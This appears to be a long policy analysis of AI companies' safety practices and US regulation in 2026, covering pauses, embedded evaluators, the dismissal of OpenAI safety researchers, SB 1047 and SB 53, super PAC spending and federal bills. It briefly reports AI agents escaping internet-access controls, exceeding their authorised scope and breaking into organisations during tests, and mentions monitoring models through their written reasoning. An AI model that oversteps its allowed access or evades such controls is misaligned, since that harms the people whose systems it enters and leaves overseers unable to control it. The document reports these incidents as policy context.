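| 29 September | Talks reported to have stalled; White House accord signed | |
| 1 October | | First report of dismissals at OpenAI |

OpenAI's first pause lasted two weeks and covered reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for models it was preparing to release. The company also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Senators had not yet published their bill, so OpenAI had little reason to think a short pause would affect a vote. The break-in was the more likely cause, because OpenAI had reason to fear another.

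The September pauses suggest the same conclusion. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past the controls on its internet access, and OpenAI then paused most other work that let its most capable models use tools. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, also reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Yet the threat of a new law was fading. *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) had reported on 16 September that the chance of action before the midterms was almost gone.

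The shelved release comes close to demonstrating safety staff's authority, because a test result stopped a product launch. But it isn't clear from the public reports whether safety staff had to overrule anyone. After a summer of break-ins, the commercial staff may have been just as reluctant to release an agent that exceeded its instructions.

#### Embedded evaluators

The promise of embedded evaluators, outsiders who assess a developer's systems and practices from within the company, fits a regulatory threat better. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made it on 12 September, and Altman matched it the same day. Senators were then discussing whether to let the commerce secretary send government auditors to test the companies' products (Rozen, 2026, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*). A developer that dislikes that idea might prefer evaluators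 it has chosen itself.

Even so, the threat was not very credible. Rozen judged that the bill was unlikely to become law even if Congress passed it, because Trump had suggested he would not sign new rules. The promise also came soon after METR and Redwood had shown what outsiders could discover, and four days after Coxon's resignation. On 9 September, OpenAI had asked Congress for mandatory national requirements, so if the company was trying to prevent anything, it was probably trying to prevent a particular version of the law.

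#### Anthropic's engineers

Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Its own models had broken into three organisations during tests (Blackburn, 2026, *Americans Are Raising the Alarm on AI Harms*). In June, the government had also forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks (CNA, *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*). Anthropic had just lost three weeks of sales because the government used a power it already had, so the company did not need a new bill to make it spend more on security.

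Anthropic could have made the move for commercial reasons, without any government pressure, because business customers pay for products that are secure, reliable and private. The move is also weak evidence about the standing of safety researchers. Reassigning an engineer from a new feature to fixing outages improves the product but does not help a colleague who is studying whether a model will deceive its users. Anthropic did give up product work, but the researchers may have had no more say over releases than before.

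AI-related shares fell worldwide on 14 September after the two chief executives called for slower development. This first market reaction doesn't support the critics who saw the calls as a bid to please investors, though a private investor worried about lawsuits might have reacted differently from someone trading chip stocks.

The incidents best explain the pauses. The threat of new laws probably had more influence on the evaluator promise, and Anthropic's staff moves look more like a response to commercial pressure and existing government pressure. These judgments rest mainly on timing, because the companies' internal discussions are not public.

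### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

The incidents also gave employees a chance to act together. In July more than 1,100 people at leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed. "Pacing" means slowing the development of the most advanced systems so that safety work can catch up. Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on OpenAI's safety team, coined the term in this sense, according to the letter she and two colleagues later wrote to the company.

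The signatories asked the US government to do the pacing. This avoided the free-riding problem that Anthropic had cited when it dropped its pledge to pause, because an employee could sign the letter without asking her company to lose anything to a rival. In a later post, reproduced in the newsletter thezvi, Wang put the number of signatories at 1,386 and guessed that they made up 8 to 10 percent of all staff at frontier developers, which would imply a combined workforce of roughly 14,000 to 17,000.

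The letter gave safety advocates strength in numbers, and the endorsements gave them some protection. It is less clear whether they gained authority, because a company risks little by endorsing a request that the government shows no sign of granting. The letter may have contributed to OpenAI's pause in August, since a company that depends on a few thousand hard-to-replace employees can't easily ignore a tenth of them. But the letter came out soon after the Hugging Face break-in, so it is almost impossible to separate their effects.

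### Jacob Coxon and the Senate bill

The signatories were trying to create the kind of threat that other advocates hope to use, and Jacob Coxon tried to do the same by resigning. He worked on pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a language model, so he was an internal advocate out of conviction rather than because his job required it. He had spent three years at OpenAI before moving to Anthropic in July 2026. On 8 September he announced his resignation on X and accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence".

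His posts drew nearly 76 million views within hours, according to IBTimes Australia's *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent, but added that current models posed a relatively low risk. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that concern tends to rise with seniority at AI companies.

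CNA's *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* describes a broader reaction in Congress than earlier warnings from AI employees had produced. Gold (2026) reported on 10 September, in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, that senators from both parties might introduce a bill the following week. According to LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, people who knew about the talks said that Coxon's resignation had largely motivated the bill.

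Coxon's resignation plausibly made the talks on the bill urgent, but Coxon cannot have started the bill. John Thune, the Senate's Republican leader and one of the bill's three negotiators, had told Reuters in late July that he had been working on it "for quite a while". The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings* describes the resignation as putting pressure on senators who were already writing a bill. Blackburn, a Republican senator, opened her article with Coxon's warning and then used it to promote a proposal she had unveiled earlier in the year. More than a dozen organisations asked Senate leaders for binding standards in a letter published by ARI (2026), citing the summer's incidents and whistleblower accounts.

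Public attention did not produce a law. Three weeks after the resignation, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bill before the election. Some interest remained after the Democrats' victory, when Senator Ted Cruz, another of the negotiators, said he hoped the parties could agree on catastrophic risk in the new Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.

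Usually a threat arrives from outside and an advocate uses it, but Coxon's case reverses that order. Resigning also has a drawback that the letter did not have, because someone who resigns can no longer attend the meetings where colleagues decide on the next release, and can do it only once. The colleagues who stay may benefit, because executives now know that ignoring them can end in a Senate hearing. But executives may also conclude that employees who talk to outsiders are dangerous. Anthropic, at least, responded mildly in public, saying that it would keep testing its models aggressively and wanted to work with the industry on the pace of releases.

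### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, three members of its safety staff. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. Balesni had also worked on that investigation, and was working with other companies to preserve "monitorability", the ability to catch a model misbehaving by following its written reasoning.

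#### The researchers' account

A week later the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. They denied mishandling information and said they had acted in good faith within the company's practices. Each also described the dismissal in a post on X.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, orally and without details, that he was fired because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). He believed the real reason was his months of warnings about the loss of monitorability (The Indian Express, 2026, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*).

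Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and had implied that he leaked intellectual property, which he denied. According to the letter, he had consulted his managers and removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that he thought OpenAI had fired the three researchers for putting safety above the company's near-term interests.

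Wang, by contrast, said OpenAI told her she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked, and she then opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive immediately. The researchers also denied being the source of an article in The Information about the monitorability of OpenAI's latest model.

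#### OpenAI's account

OpenAI denied retaliation. In a statement that Financial Express prints in full, its research leaders said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers described in their letter. The leaders said OpenAI forgave good-faith mistakes, had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, had supported the three researchers' work and generally kept employment matters private.

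OpenAI told NPR that each of the three fired employees had violated its policies more than once and that their misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). It also said it agreed with the letter's recommendations to keep the promise on embedded evaluators, preserve monitorability and let safety researchers talk openly with outsiders. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

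#### Weighing the two accounts

OpenAI has not published the investigation's findings, so outsiders can't test the company's central claim. This silence is weak evidence against the claim, because even an employer with good reasons may have legal and ethical grounds for withholding them. The researchers have given more detail, but only about what they say OpenAI told them. If the company didn't tell them its main reason, as its statement implies, their accounts could be honest but incomplete.

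Critics point to an earlier dispute over OpenAI's firing of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, in April 2024. He says he had taken security concerns to the board and that the company's stated reason for firing him was a document he had shared with outside researchers. OpenAI said his concerns did not lead to his dismissal. Some former employees are more suspicious because the two cases are similar, but two disputed cases do not establish a policy of retaliation. A company with valuable secrets will sometimes dismiss people for sharing them, and safety researchers share more than most employees because they work with outsiders.

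The regulatory threat does not establish why OpenAI dismissed the three either. The Senate talks were stalling at the time, which would fit a company that no longer needed to please legislators. But a thorough investigation presumably began earlier, when the bill still had momentum. The dismissals were also likely to attract attention from Congress, where Senator Josh Hawley had already sent OpenAI 16 questions about the Hugging Face break-in, and a company that wanted only to silence critics could have chosen a time when it was under less scrutiny.

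### Staff who work with outside evaluators

The privacy officers in Bamberger and Mulligan's study gained influence at work through contact with outsiders, because they brought back news of what regulators disliked. Korbak and Balesni also dealt with outsiders, but in their case information flowed out of the company. An employee who helps an evaluator has to share things the company knows, some of which may be embarrassing or commercially valuable.

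Such an employee needs clear rules more than the privacy officer does. According to the researchers' letter, OpenAI was still developing its internal policies during the Hugging Face investigation. When policies are unsettled, an employee can follow her team's practice and still break a written policy, so both sides could believe they were right. The three researchers asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with external safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess".

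Whoever is right, other employees know that three colleagues who worked closely with evaluators or campaigned for slower development lost their jobs, and they don't know exactly why. A cautious engineer might now answer an evaluator's question narrowly and not mention a log file the evaluator didn't ask about. Evaluators depend on employees to volunteer such information, because newcomers to a large company seldom know where its problems are. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, similarly wrote that embedded evaluators can only work if researchers have clear lines of trust with both the evaluators and the executives.

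OpenAI said on 9 October that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. A contract could state which records an evaluator may see and protect employees who provide them, which would also make real leaks easier to identify. But the company would write those terms with an evaluator it had chosen, and the two could later agree to loosen them. KSL reports that David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader of OpenAI's safety team, told the Associated Press that self-policing was "no substitute for hard law". *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats have since signalled that they will examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents. If they take up the Hugging Face case, the employees who dealt with METR would be obvious witnesses.

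## California's SB 1047 and the industry's political response

An industry that expects a law can also try to defeat it. In the illustrative calculation, a law that would cost a firm 100 had an even chance of passing, and a voluntary programme reduced the firm's total expected cost from 50 to 40. If a lobbying campaign cost 40 and cut the law's chance of passing to 25 percent, a firm that paid for the whole campaign would expect to lose 65, more than the 50 it would lose by doing nothing. But if four such firms split the cost, each would pay 10 and expect to lose 25 to the law. Each firm would then lobby, because that total of 35 is less than the 40 it would expect to lose with the programme.

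Firms can share the cost of lobbying because one campaign protects all of them, whereas each has to pay for its own restraint. A firm could still free ride on its competitors' campaign, but trade associations reduce that problem by lobbying with dues their members have already paid. Lobbying can also lower the cost of a law without making it less likely to pass. For example, if the firms get the cost down from 100 to 60, each saves 20.

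AI developers tried both kinds of lobbying on SB 1047, the California bill on the largest models.

### What SB 1047 would have required

State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. It also covered models made by spending more than $10 million on further training of a covered model.

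Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, have a way to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol would have had to explain how the developer would test for "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. A developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. According to CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), developers would also have had to undergo a yearly outside audit from 2026 and report safety incidents to the state attorney general, who could have sued them.

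Two provisions would have directly helped safety advocates inside companies. Developers would have had to make senior staff responsible for ensuring that colleagues followed the protocol, and they could not have punished an employee who warned the state about an unreasonable risk. A safety researcher who objected to a release could then have cited state law as well as company policy.

The protocols resembled the frontier safety frameworks that several developers had already published. According to *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (Office of Senator Wiener, 2024), the bill would require companies to run safety tests they had already publicly promised. This is close to the ratchet effect, in which officials learn from a firm's restraint how much it can manage. In a letter to the Assembly, Anthropic (2024) reported that it had applied its own framework to two major product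 launches and found the burden reasonable for any company that could afford to train a covered model.

### Supporters and opponents

The bill's academic supporters included Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of modern AI. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called it the "bare minimum for effective regulation" and pointed out that it did not require a licence. Imbue, a small developer that thought the bill might one day cover it, also supported it, according to the campaign page *Support for SB 1047*. In September, more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign the bill, although several of those companies opposed it.

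Google and Meta sent letters of concern to Wiener, ThePrint reported. NDTV described fierce opposition from start-ups and venture capitalists. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called the requirements premature and asked for a veto. After legislators amended the bill in August, the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) welcomed the changes but still saw "substantial problems".

OpenAI (2024) argued that only the federal government had the expertise to handle risks such as biological weapons, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation. As evidence of federal progress, it cited the voluntary commitments the White House had obtained in 2023. Union Carbide had similarly used Responsible Care to refuse stricter environmental practices.

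Wiener replied that OpenAI's letter did not criticise a single provision of the bill, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right; OpenAI objected to having the attorney general and a new state board enforce the bill, but it did not argue that the required tests were too expensive or technically wrong. It also supported three federal bills, which it said would back a federal safety institute, give researchers access to computing resources and improve AI education, but none of these measures would have required developers to test their models.

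### What Anthropic's amendments changed

Anthropic did not support the bill in July 2024 but promised to if legislators adopted all the amendments it proposed. It opposed having the state judge safety plans in advance. Under its amendments, companies would have to publish a plan and be honest about following it, but they could decide what it contained. A company would share liability for a catastrophe that its poor plan helped cause.

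Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew the best safety practices, so officials might make the wrong ones compulsory. When the company first applied its own framework to a product launch, it found many ambiguities. But liability only deters a company that expects to be able to pay damages, and it may come too late for the victims of a catastrophe. Anthropic's proposal would still have let the state act before any harm occurred if a catastrophic risk was imminent.

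In a second letter in August, Anthropic (2024) judged that the amended bill was about halfway between the original and its own proposal. The table compares some of its requests with the result.

| Anthropic's request | Result in the amended bill |
| --- | --- |
| Limit enforcement before any harm | Much narrower, but the attorney general could still seek court orders |
| Abolish the planned Frontier Model Division | Abolished, with some powers moved to an existing agency |
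| Let the quality of a company's plan affect its liability | Adopted |
| Allow 15 days instead of 72 hours to report an incident | Not adopted |
| Drop checks on customers who buy large amounts of computing power | Not adopted |
| Narrow the protection for whistleblowers | Not adopted |

Anthropic now thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It still considered the whistleblower protections too broad and open to abuse. In July it had proposed limiting them to employees who reported false statements about a safety plan or failures to follow it. That would have excluded employees who thought the plan itself was inadequate. A company can therefore support safety legislation without supporting more legal power for its own safety staff.

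### The veto and SB 53

The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to FastDemocracy. Newsom (2024) vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that it covered only the most expensive models, although smaller ones might become just as dangerous, and that it applied strict standards to large models even when they performed basic tasks.

The lobbying probably mattered, but Newsom's veto message differed in part from the industry's case. He rejected the view that California had no role in national security risks and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted". This does not prove that he ignored the companies, since a governor can respond to pressure without adopting the arguments that came with it. He also promised to work on another law, so the veto only postponed the regulatory threat.

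Newsom then convened a group of experts, which reported in June 2025. Wiener used its recommendations in a new bill, SB 53. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the July draft, called the bill narrower than SB 1047. The draft dropped the state board and the requirement that developers be able to shut a model down. It would have developers publish a safety protocol but let them decide what it required, and they would have to report serious incidents within 15 days in most cases.

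These terms closely resembled what Anthropic had requested a year earlier, but the draft left out liability, which Anthropic had called the core of its proposal. Some technology groups, including the Chamber of Progress, still opposed the bill. In September Anthropic (2025) endorsed it, saying that it would prefer federal rules but that AI would advance before Washington acted. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it now requires large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks.

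Opponents of SB 1047 had therefore delayed regulation by a year and ended up with a law that cost less to comply with. In the calculation's terms, they reduced the cost of regulation more than the likelihood that it would eventually pass.

### The push for federal preemption

Defeating a bill in California does not stop New York from passing a similar one. Federal preemption could block such laws in all 50 states at once, so opponents have reason to campaign much harder for it.

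In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a tax and spending bill. The Senate removed its own version from the bill in July. In December 2025 President Trump tried to restrain the states without Congress by issuing an executive order, but an executive order can't repeal a state law.

A draft bill published in June 2026, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, combined preemption of state laws with federal duties for developers. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the bill would bar states for three years from specifically regulating the development of AI models, but they could still regulate how people use AI. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million would have to publish safety frameworks and could face penalties of up to $1 million a day. The sponsors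 said the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could enforce the federal standards. A California law requiring developers to summarise their training data would no longer apply.

The draft offered much more in return for preemption than the moratorium had. A developer that disliked having 50 sets of state rules could support the draft without opposing all regulation. But Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that it would turn the minimum that states now require into a federal maximum. If a new danger appeared in the second year, a state could not pass a law on how developers train their models, even if Congress did nothing.

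### Money in the 2026 midterm elections

Both sides also used super PACs to try to influence who would write the next bills. These political committees can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with the candidates they support.

Leading the Future started in August 2025, a month after the Senate rejected the moratorium. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the group's central demand as a single national framework in place of differing state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $25 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife were also among the largest donors.

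Public First, which Carson co-founded, supports stricter rules. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million. Anthropic itself gave millions to a non-profit associated with Public First on condition that the money did not go to elections, but the donation may still free other donors' money for campaigns.

#### The campaign against Alex Bores

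The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law and was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him in the Democratic primary of June 2026, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, according to NDTV Profit. Bores lost the primary to Micah Lasher.

The result is poor evidence that the industry's money decided the race, since Bores's supporters at Public First spent nearly twice as much as his opponents at Leading the Future. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the defeat of Bores, an experienced legislator, did not give Leading the Future an obvious ally. Other politicians may still have learned that writing an AI law can bring millions of dollars in hostile advertising. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that Bores thought the spending had drawn attention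 to AI as an issue.

#### How much the groups spent

Published totals for the midterms differ widely, mainly because they count different things.

| Source | Amount | What it counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NDTV Profit | At least $54 million | Leading the Future, all midterm spending |
| NDTV Profit | More than $63 million | Public First, by its own count |
| Sledge | $50.7 million | Both networks, primaries only, from federal filings |
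| Stan | $79 million | AI super PACs in 68 House and Senate races |
| Bot Mutiny | $7.4 million | Leading the Future, general election, up to 26 October |

The two groups' totals add up to at least $117 million, $38 million more than the count for congressional races. Part of the difference is spending on other races, such as the more than $2 million Leading the Future spent on the race for governor of Florida. Public First's total may also include transfers to other committees. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* mentions a $3 million transfer to a committee supporting Wiener. The Florida spending and this transfer explain only about $5 million of the difference. The rest may be overhead and general advertising about AI. Leading the Future also routed more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, which makes its spending harder to trace.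 A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

Some reports give larger sums because they count what wealthy donors gave to politics in general. For example, *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) attributes $116 million to Andreessen and Horowitz.

#### The results in November

Voters elected 41 of the 48 congressional candidates whom Leading the Future backed, with two of the other races still undecided when NDTV Profit reported. Ten of the 17 candidates whom Public First backed won. These rates are weak evidence of influence, because Leading the Future mostly supported candidates in safe seats. Sledge calculated that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

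The industry did badly in close races. Two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, and she lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. But Democrats did well across the country, and most Republicans whom either network supported in close races lost. Public First's winners included Wiener, the author of SB 1047, and Manny Rutinel, who had written Colorado's AI law and made his record on AI central to his campaign.

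Winning candidates also don't always vote as their donors hope. Byron Donalds, whom Leading the Future supported in Florida, later came out in favour of state AI regulation. Spending on safe seats can still buy access to legislators, and a group that mainly wants to block laws needs fewer allies than one that wants to pass them.

### Why positions moved

In September 2026 OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules. This was a smaller reversal than it appears, because the company had already wanted federal regulation in 2024, but its request for binding duties on developers was new. Anthropic moved in a similar direction. It opposed the first version of SB 1047, then endorsed SB 53 and later drafted a federal bill, though both were narrower than the bill it had opposed.

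Brockman had given Leading the Future $25 million earlier in the year. According to NDTV Profit, he backed out of giving another $25 million after OpenAI employees strongly objected over the Bores race. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* dates his decision to September, citing the New York Times. If the report is right, employees changed how one of their executives used his own money, but this concession did not give safety staff any more say over a release.

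Public opinion is the best explanation for the timing of these moves. They came after the summer's break-ins, while anger about data centres was growing. In NBC's election-day exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. An unpopular company has reason to stop publicly opposing regulation even if its executives haven't changed their minds. Public opinion explains Anthropic's position in 2024 less well, because the company gave SB 1047 qualified support when most of its competitors opposed the bill and few voters had heard of it.

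Either conviction or competitive advantage could explain that support. The bills largely exempted small companies, so they fit poorly with the charge, often made by critics, that large developers want rules smaller rivals can't afford. SB 1047 applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and the federal draft only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Newsom complained that SB 1047 left out smaller models. Andreessen and Horowitz, who invest in start-ups, still opposed strict regulation, perhaps because they expect some of those companies to grow past the thresholds or to depend on the large models.

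The charge is more convincing when it concerns large competitors. Anthropic complained in its August letter that some companies had not adopted safety frameworks and that others were vague about theirs. A law would have cost those companies more than Anthropic, which already had a framework. This fits Denicolò's model, in which a firm complies early to bring about a stricter law. But a company that sincerely wanted its competitors to take precautions would support the same law. The two motives would lead to different positions only on a rule that cost Anthropic more than its rivals, and SB 1047 offers no clear example.

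### Whether the threat also produced safety work

There is little evidence that SB 1047 led developers to adopt new safeguards while they were fighting it. Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety frameworks predated the bill, and the commitment developers made at the Seoul summit explains the later frameworks better than the bill does, although Newsom's promise of another law may have contributed. Google published its framework while the bill was pending, but this was also only days before the summit. OpenAI's decision to let a board committee delay releases fits the bill's timetable more closely, but the departures of its safety leaders could also explain it.

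The influence of voluntary frameworks on legislation is easier to trace. Developers wrote the frameworks, and Wiener modelled a bill on them. After developers fought that bill, California enacted a version that largely let them decide what the frameworks contain.

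## How credible is the threat of a US federal AI law?

From January 2027, a party that wants stricter AI rules than the president does will control both chambers of Congress. A bill introduced there gives a developer reason to act only if Congress has the votes to pass it, the president signs it, and an agency enforces it. The penalties must also be large relative to the company's size, and the law must arrive soon enough to affect decisions the company is making now. For the bill to encourage self-regulation, the developer must also believe that Congress will hold back if the company behaves well.

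### The main bills

The table shows where the main proposals on frontier safety stood on 1 December 2026. Most of the details come from Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Bills that haven't passed lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

| Proposal | Lead sponsors | What it would do | Status |
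| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act | Jay Obernolte (R), Lori Trahan (D) | Require incident reports, audits and safety assessments; let the commerce secretary suspend a model | Before the House; Trahan is rewriting it |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Ted Lieu (D) | Make companies able to shut their systems down; let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophes | Lieu plans to push it in the new Congress |
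| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bernie Sanders (I), Greg Casar (D) | Ban the release of superintelligence; pause advanced development until a new safety agency exists | Introduced in both chambers in September |
| CLAIM Act | Lori Trahan (D) | Make developers liable when an AI system does something that would be unlawful for a person | Discussion draft |
| Human Control Over AI Act | Ro Khanna (D) | Ban models that can improve themselves until safeguards exist; punish employees who disable safeguards | Planned |

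Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, has also published a framework, not yet a bill, that calls for enforceable standards and independent audits before release.

### Votes and the veto

On election night, AP reported that the Democrats had won control of the Senate (*Democrats have won the US Senate, ending Republican dominance in Washington*). By the next morning, AP had them ahead 54 to 44, according to Boston 25 News' *Election 2026* (2026). On 1 December, Lau and colleagues put the Democrats' majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House.

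Most Senate bills need 60 votes, so the Democrats need four Republican votes if all their own members vote in favour. That seems achievable. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill dealing partly with the energy costs of data centres. Senators who want cheaper electricity may not want to regulate how companies train models, but some Republicans do. Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Chris Murphy have a bill on liability for hacking by AI agents. In the House, three Republicans and seven Democrats asked their leaders in September to take up AI safety legislation immediately, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*.

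The veto is a much bigger obstacle. Overriding it takes two-thirds of each chamber, so even a united Democratic party would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. In September, Trump argued that the government already had enough criminal and regulatory authority over AI companies, as MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards* reported. After the election he said he was open to good ideas but added, "I have total veto power, so they have to come to us."

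The Trump administration has opposed even fairly mild rules. In February it told Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican's bill that would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill then died, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). But that was a state bill, and the White House has asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Trump might sign a federal law with similar duties if it overrode state laws.

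Most Democrats would reject that bargain. The original FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing new risk transparency, audit and incident reporting duties on developers. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would let stricter state laws survive, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes. Obernolte, her Republican co-author, has not agreed to the changes. The changes make the bill easier for a Democratic House to pass but harder for Trump to sign. They also remove the protection from stricter state laws, which was the main thing many companies wanted from a federal law.

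Congress can sometimes get around a veto by attaching a measure to a bill the government badly needs, such as the yearly defence bill. Trump vetoed that bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode him. In November 2026 the leaders of both parties in the House supported adding limits on chip exports to the next defence bill. Nvidia therefore has more reason to expect a new law on exports than OpenAI has to expect one on safety testing.

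### An agency that can enforce the law, and wants to

The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". To judge whether a model does, the secretary would need people who can test it, or would have to trust the developer's results. The obvious place to find them is the department's AI centre, which began as the US AI Safety Institute and has changed its name twice. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) predicts that Congress will ask how changes in leadership and staffing have affected the centre's capacity and independence. The kill-switch bill relies on the Department of Homeland Security, whose cybersecurity agency has lost staff and money.

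Expertise also won't help if the government doesn't want to act. The secretaries of both departments answer to the president, and the FRONTIER Act leaves one of them to determine whether a catastrophic risk exists. The Federal Trade Commission has been moving against state AI laws. In July it voted 2–0 to seek comment on a statement that federal rules override some of them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

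A president can decline to enforce a federal law, as happened with TikTok. In 2024 Congress passed a law requiring the app's Chinese owner to sell it or lose access to the American market. The deadline came in January 2025, and Trump repeatedly told the Justice Department not to enforce the law while he sought a deal. An AI developer could hope for similar treatment. The two liability bills would be harder to block this way, because people harmed by an AI system could sue without waiting for an agency to act.

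### Penalties large enough to matter

The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act has a revenue threshold of $500 million and a maximum penalty of $1 million a day. Over a year, that penalty would cost a developer just above the threshold nearly three-quarters of its revenue, and a developer with revenue of $50 billion less than 1 percent.

Suspending a model can cost a company far more than fines. If the larger company had to stop all sales for three weeks, it would lose about $2.9 billion in revenue, compared with $21 million in fines over the same period. But in June 2026 the government made Anthropic suspend its models for almost three weeks without a new law. A statutory power to suspend models would therefore add less to the existing threat than it seems to, although it could make suspensions more predictable.

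The penalties in Khanna's bill would do the most to change arguments inside a company. If an engineer could go to prison for disabling a safeguard, she would have a personal reason to refuse, and her manager would find it hard to insist. However, the bill would also ban a whole class of models, which makes it one of the least likely to become law.

### A date near enough to matter

The National Law Review warns that many of the proposals may not become law before the 2028 election cycle, and Trump stays in office until January 2029. If his successor signed a safety law that spring and it took effect a year later, it would apply to models that nobody has begun to design, so the prospect of such a law gives a product manager little reason to delay a release in 2027. It might matter more to executives choosing a data centre or a long chip contract, because they will still be paying for those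 in 2030.

WilmerHale thinks a high-profile cyberattack using AI could speed up legislation and give lawmakers room to pass more sweeping measures.

### A believable promise to hold back

In *Legislative Threats* (2008), the legal scholar Guy Halfteck treats the threat of legislation as a form of regulation in its own right. For the threat to work, companies must believe that the law will pass if they refuse to change. They must also believe that it won't pass if they do change, since otherwise they would bear the costs of both the change and the law.

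Nobody in the new Congress can credibly make that second promise. A committee chair can shelve her own bill but can't stop another committee from writing one. Many members also have reasons to legislate regardless of what companies do. In one exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The ten House members who wrote to their leaders in September said that Congress could not rely on companies' "self-selected public reporting of incidents".

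If Trump would veto a safety law however badly developers behaved, they would gain nothing from behaving well. Good behavior is more likely to influence the Republicans whose votes could break a filibuster or make a veto politically damaging. These Republicans probably care more about whether another AI agent breaks into someone's computers than about a new policy document. The current threat of a federal law should therefore help security engineers and people who test agents more than people who write frameworks.

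### Oversight without a new law

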